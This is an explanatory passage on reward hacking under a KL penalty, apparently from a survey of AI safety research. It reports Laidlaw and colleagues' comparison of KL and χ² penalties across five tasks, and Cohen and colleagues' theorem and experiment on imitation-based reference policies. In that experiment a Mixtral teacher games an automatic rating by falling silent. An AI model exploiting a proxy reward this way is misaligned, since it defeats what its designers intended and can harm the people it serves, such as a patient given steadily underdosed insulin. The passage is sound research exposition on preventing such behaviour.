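A penalty on KL divergence from the reference policy can fail to prevent serious harm for two reasons. First, KL divergence depends on the logarithm of the probability ratio, and the logarithm grows slowly. If a disaster has a one-in-a-million chance under the reference policy and a one-in-ten chance with the agent, the KL divergence is only about 1.1, while the χ² divergence is about 10,000. Second, developers compare actions instead of the situations that result. A program that controls a diabetic's insulin could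 give slightly less than usual every time. Each dose would look normal, but the patient's blood sugar could end up far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that almost no penalty on actions alone can guarantee a limit on the loss of true reward.

They tested the penalties on five tasks. The table gives the median true reward over five runs, where higher is better and each row has its own scale.

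| Task | Reference policy | Proxy, no penalty | KL penalty on actions | χ² penalty on situations and actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic restrictions | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 |
| Insulin | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 |

Without a penalty, the agent did worse than the reference policy on every task. The χ² penalty improved performance on all five, while the KL penalty made little difference to the pandemic and insulin results. For the chatbot, which gives a single response, penalising actions and penalising situations are equivalent. However, the table reports each penalty at its best strength, which a designer who couldn't observe the true reward would have to guess. The χ² penalty seemed to work well over a wider range of strengths,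 which would make guessing easier.

### When the trusted policy is only an imitation

Designers seldom have a formula for how a careful person behaves, so they usually train a program to predict it and use that program as the reference policy. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows that this can undermine a KL penalty.

A program that imitates a person may give a small probability to an action she would never take, because it has too little data to rule the action out. An agent that copies the program exactly, with a KL divergence of zero, can therefore sometimes take that action. If the limit allows some divergence, the agent can also take it far more often. A limit of 10 *nats* (the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms) is enough to turn a behaviour with a probability of 1 in 22,000 into a certainty.

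Their main theorem concerns an ideal imitator that considers every computable hypothesis about the person and gives shorter ones a higher prior. The argument has four steps:

1. Take any hypothesis about how the person behaves. Add an instruction to switch to a high-scoring policy once some event happens for the first time.
2. Until that event, the two hypotheses make identical predictions, so no amount of data can change their relative odds.
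3. If the extra instruction takes n bits to describe, the altered hypothesis has at least 1/2ⁿ of the original's probability.
4. When the event happens, the agent can therefore switch to the high-scoring policy at a cost of at most n bits of KL divergence, however long it goes on.

A 30-bit instruction would use at most about 21 nats. More data helps only by making simple new events rarer, and Cohen and colleagues prove that this happens extremely slowly. The theorem is worrying mainly because policies that score very highly on an imperfect goal may be both simple and harmful.

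In an experiment to see whether anything similar happens in practice, a language model was trained to play a teacher talking to a student. The teacher earned more reward when an automatic rating of the student's replies was more positive. The reference policy was the same model, Mixtral, before this training, when it only predicted text. The teacher had a fixed allowance of KL divergence from the reference policy for the whole conversation.

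With an allowance of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then also said nothing, and the rating program scored each empty reply as neutral, at 0.5 out of 1. Silence let the teacher fit many such replies into the conversation. Starting to be silent used much of the allowance, but continuing used little, because the language model itself predicted more silence once the pattern was established. With 10 nats, the teacher managed this silence only part of the time. Another language model compared the transcripts and preferred the original teacher to the 20-nat teacher 89% of the time, and to the 10-nat teacher 85% of the time.

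Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one real conversation in 22,000 has a teacher who keeps answering a student with silence. If they are right, the 10-nat teacher stayed within its allowance relative to the imitation but exceeded it relative to real people. The experiment supports the claim that exploiting simple, unlikely behaviour uses little of the allowance. It doesn't test whether high-scoring policies are generally simple, and the silence it produced is far from catastrophic.

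A quantilizer that draws from a learned imitation of a person has the same weakness. If the imitation gives a disastrous action a 1% chance, the bound allows the quantilizer a chance of up to 5%, even if the person would never take that action.

Cohen and colleagues instead propose a pessimistic imitator. It keeps every sufficiently plausible hypothesis about the person, by the same test that Bengio and colleagues use for theories of harm. It then gives each action the lowest probability it has under any of these hypotheses. Suppose one hypothesis gives two actions probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, and another gives them 0.4 and 0.6. The imitator takes the first action with probability 0.4 and the second with probability 0.3, and asks the person for help in the remaining 30% of cases.

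If the imitator keeps the true hypothesis, it never gives an action a higher probability than the person does. An agent within a given KL allowance of the imitator is then within the same allowance of the person, and can never do something she would never do. The quantilizer's bound also then holds relative to the person again. The designers can bring the chance of keeping the true hypothesis as close to 1 as they like by making the test more lenient, but this can make the imitator ask for help more often.

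The agent may need a lot of help. An earlier theorem by Cohen and colleagues shows that the cubes of the probabilities of asking for help at each step have a finite sum. The probability therefore falls towards zero, but perhaps slowly. If it were 1/t^0.4 at step t, the sum would be finite, yet the agent would ask for help more than 6,000 times in the first million steps. Nobody yet knows how to build a practical version of this imitator, so Cohen and colleagues could not test it. They also expect that staying close to human behaviour would limit how far an agent could surpass people.
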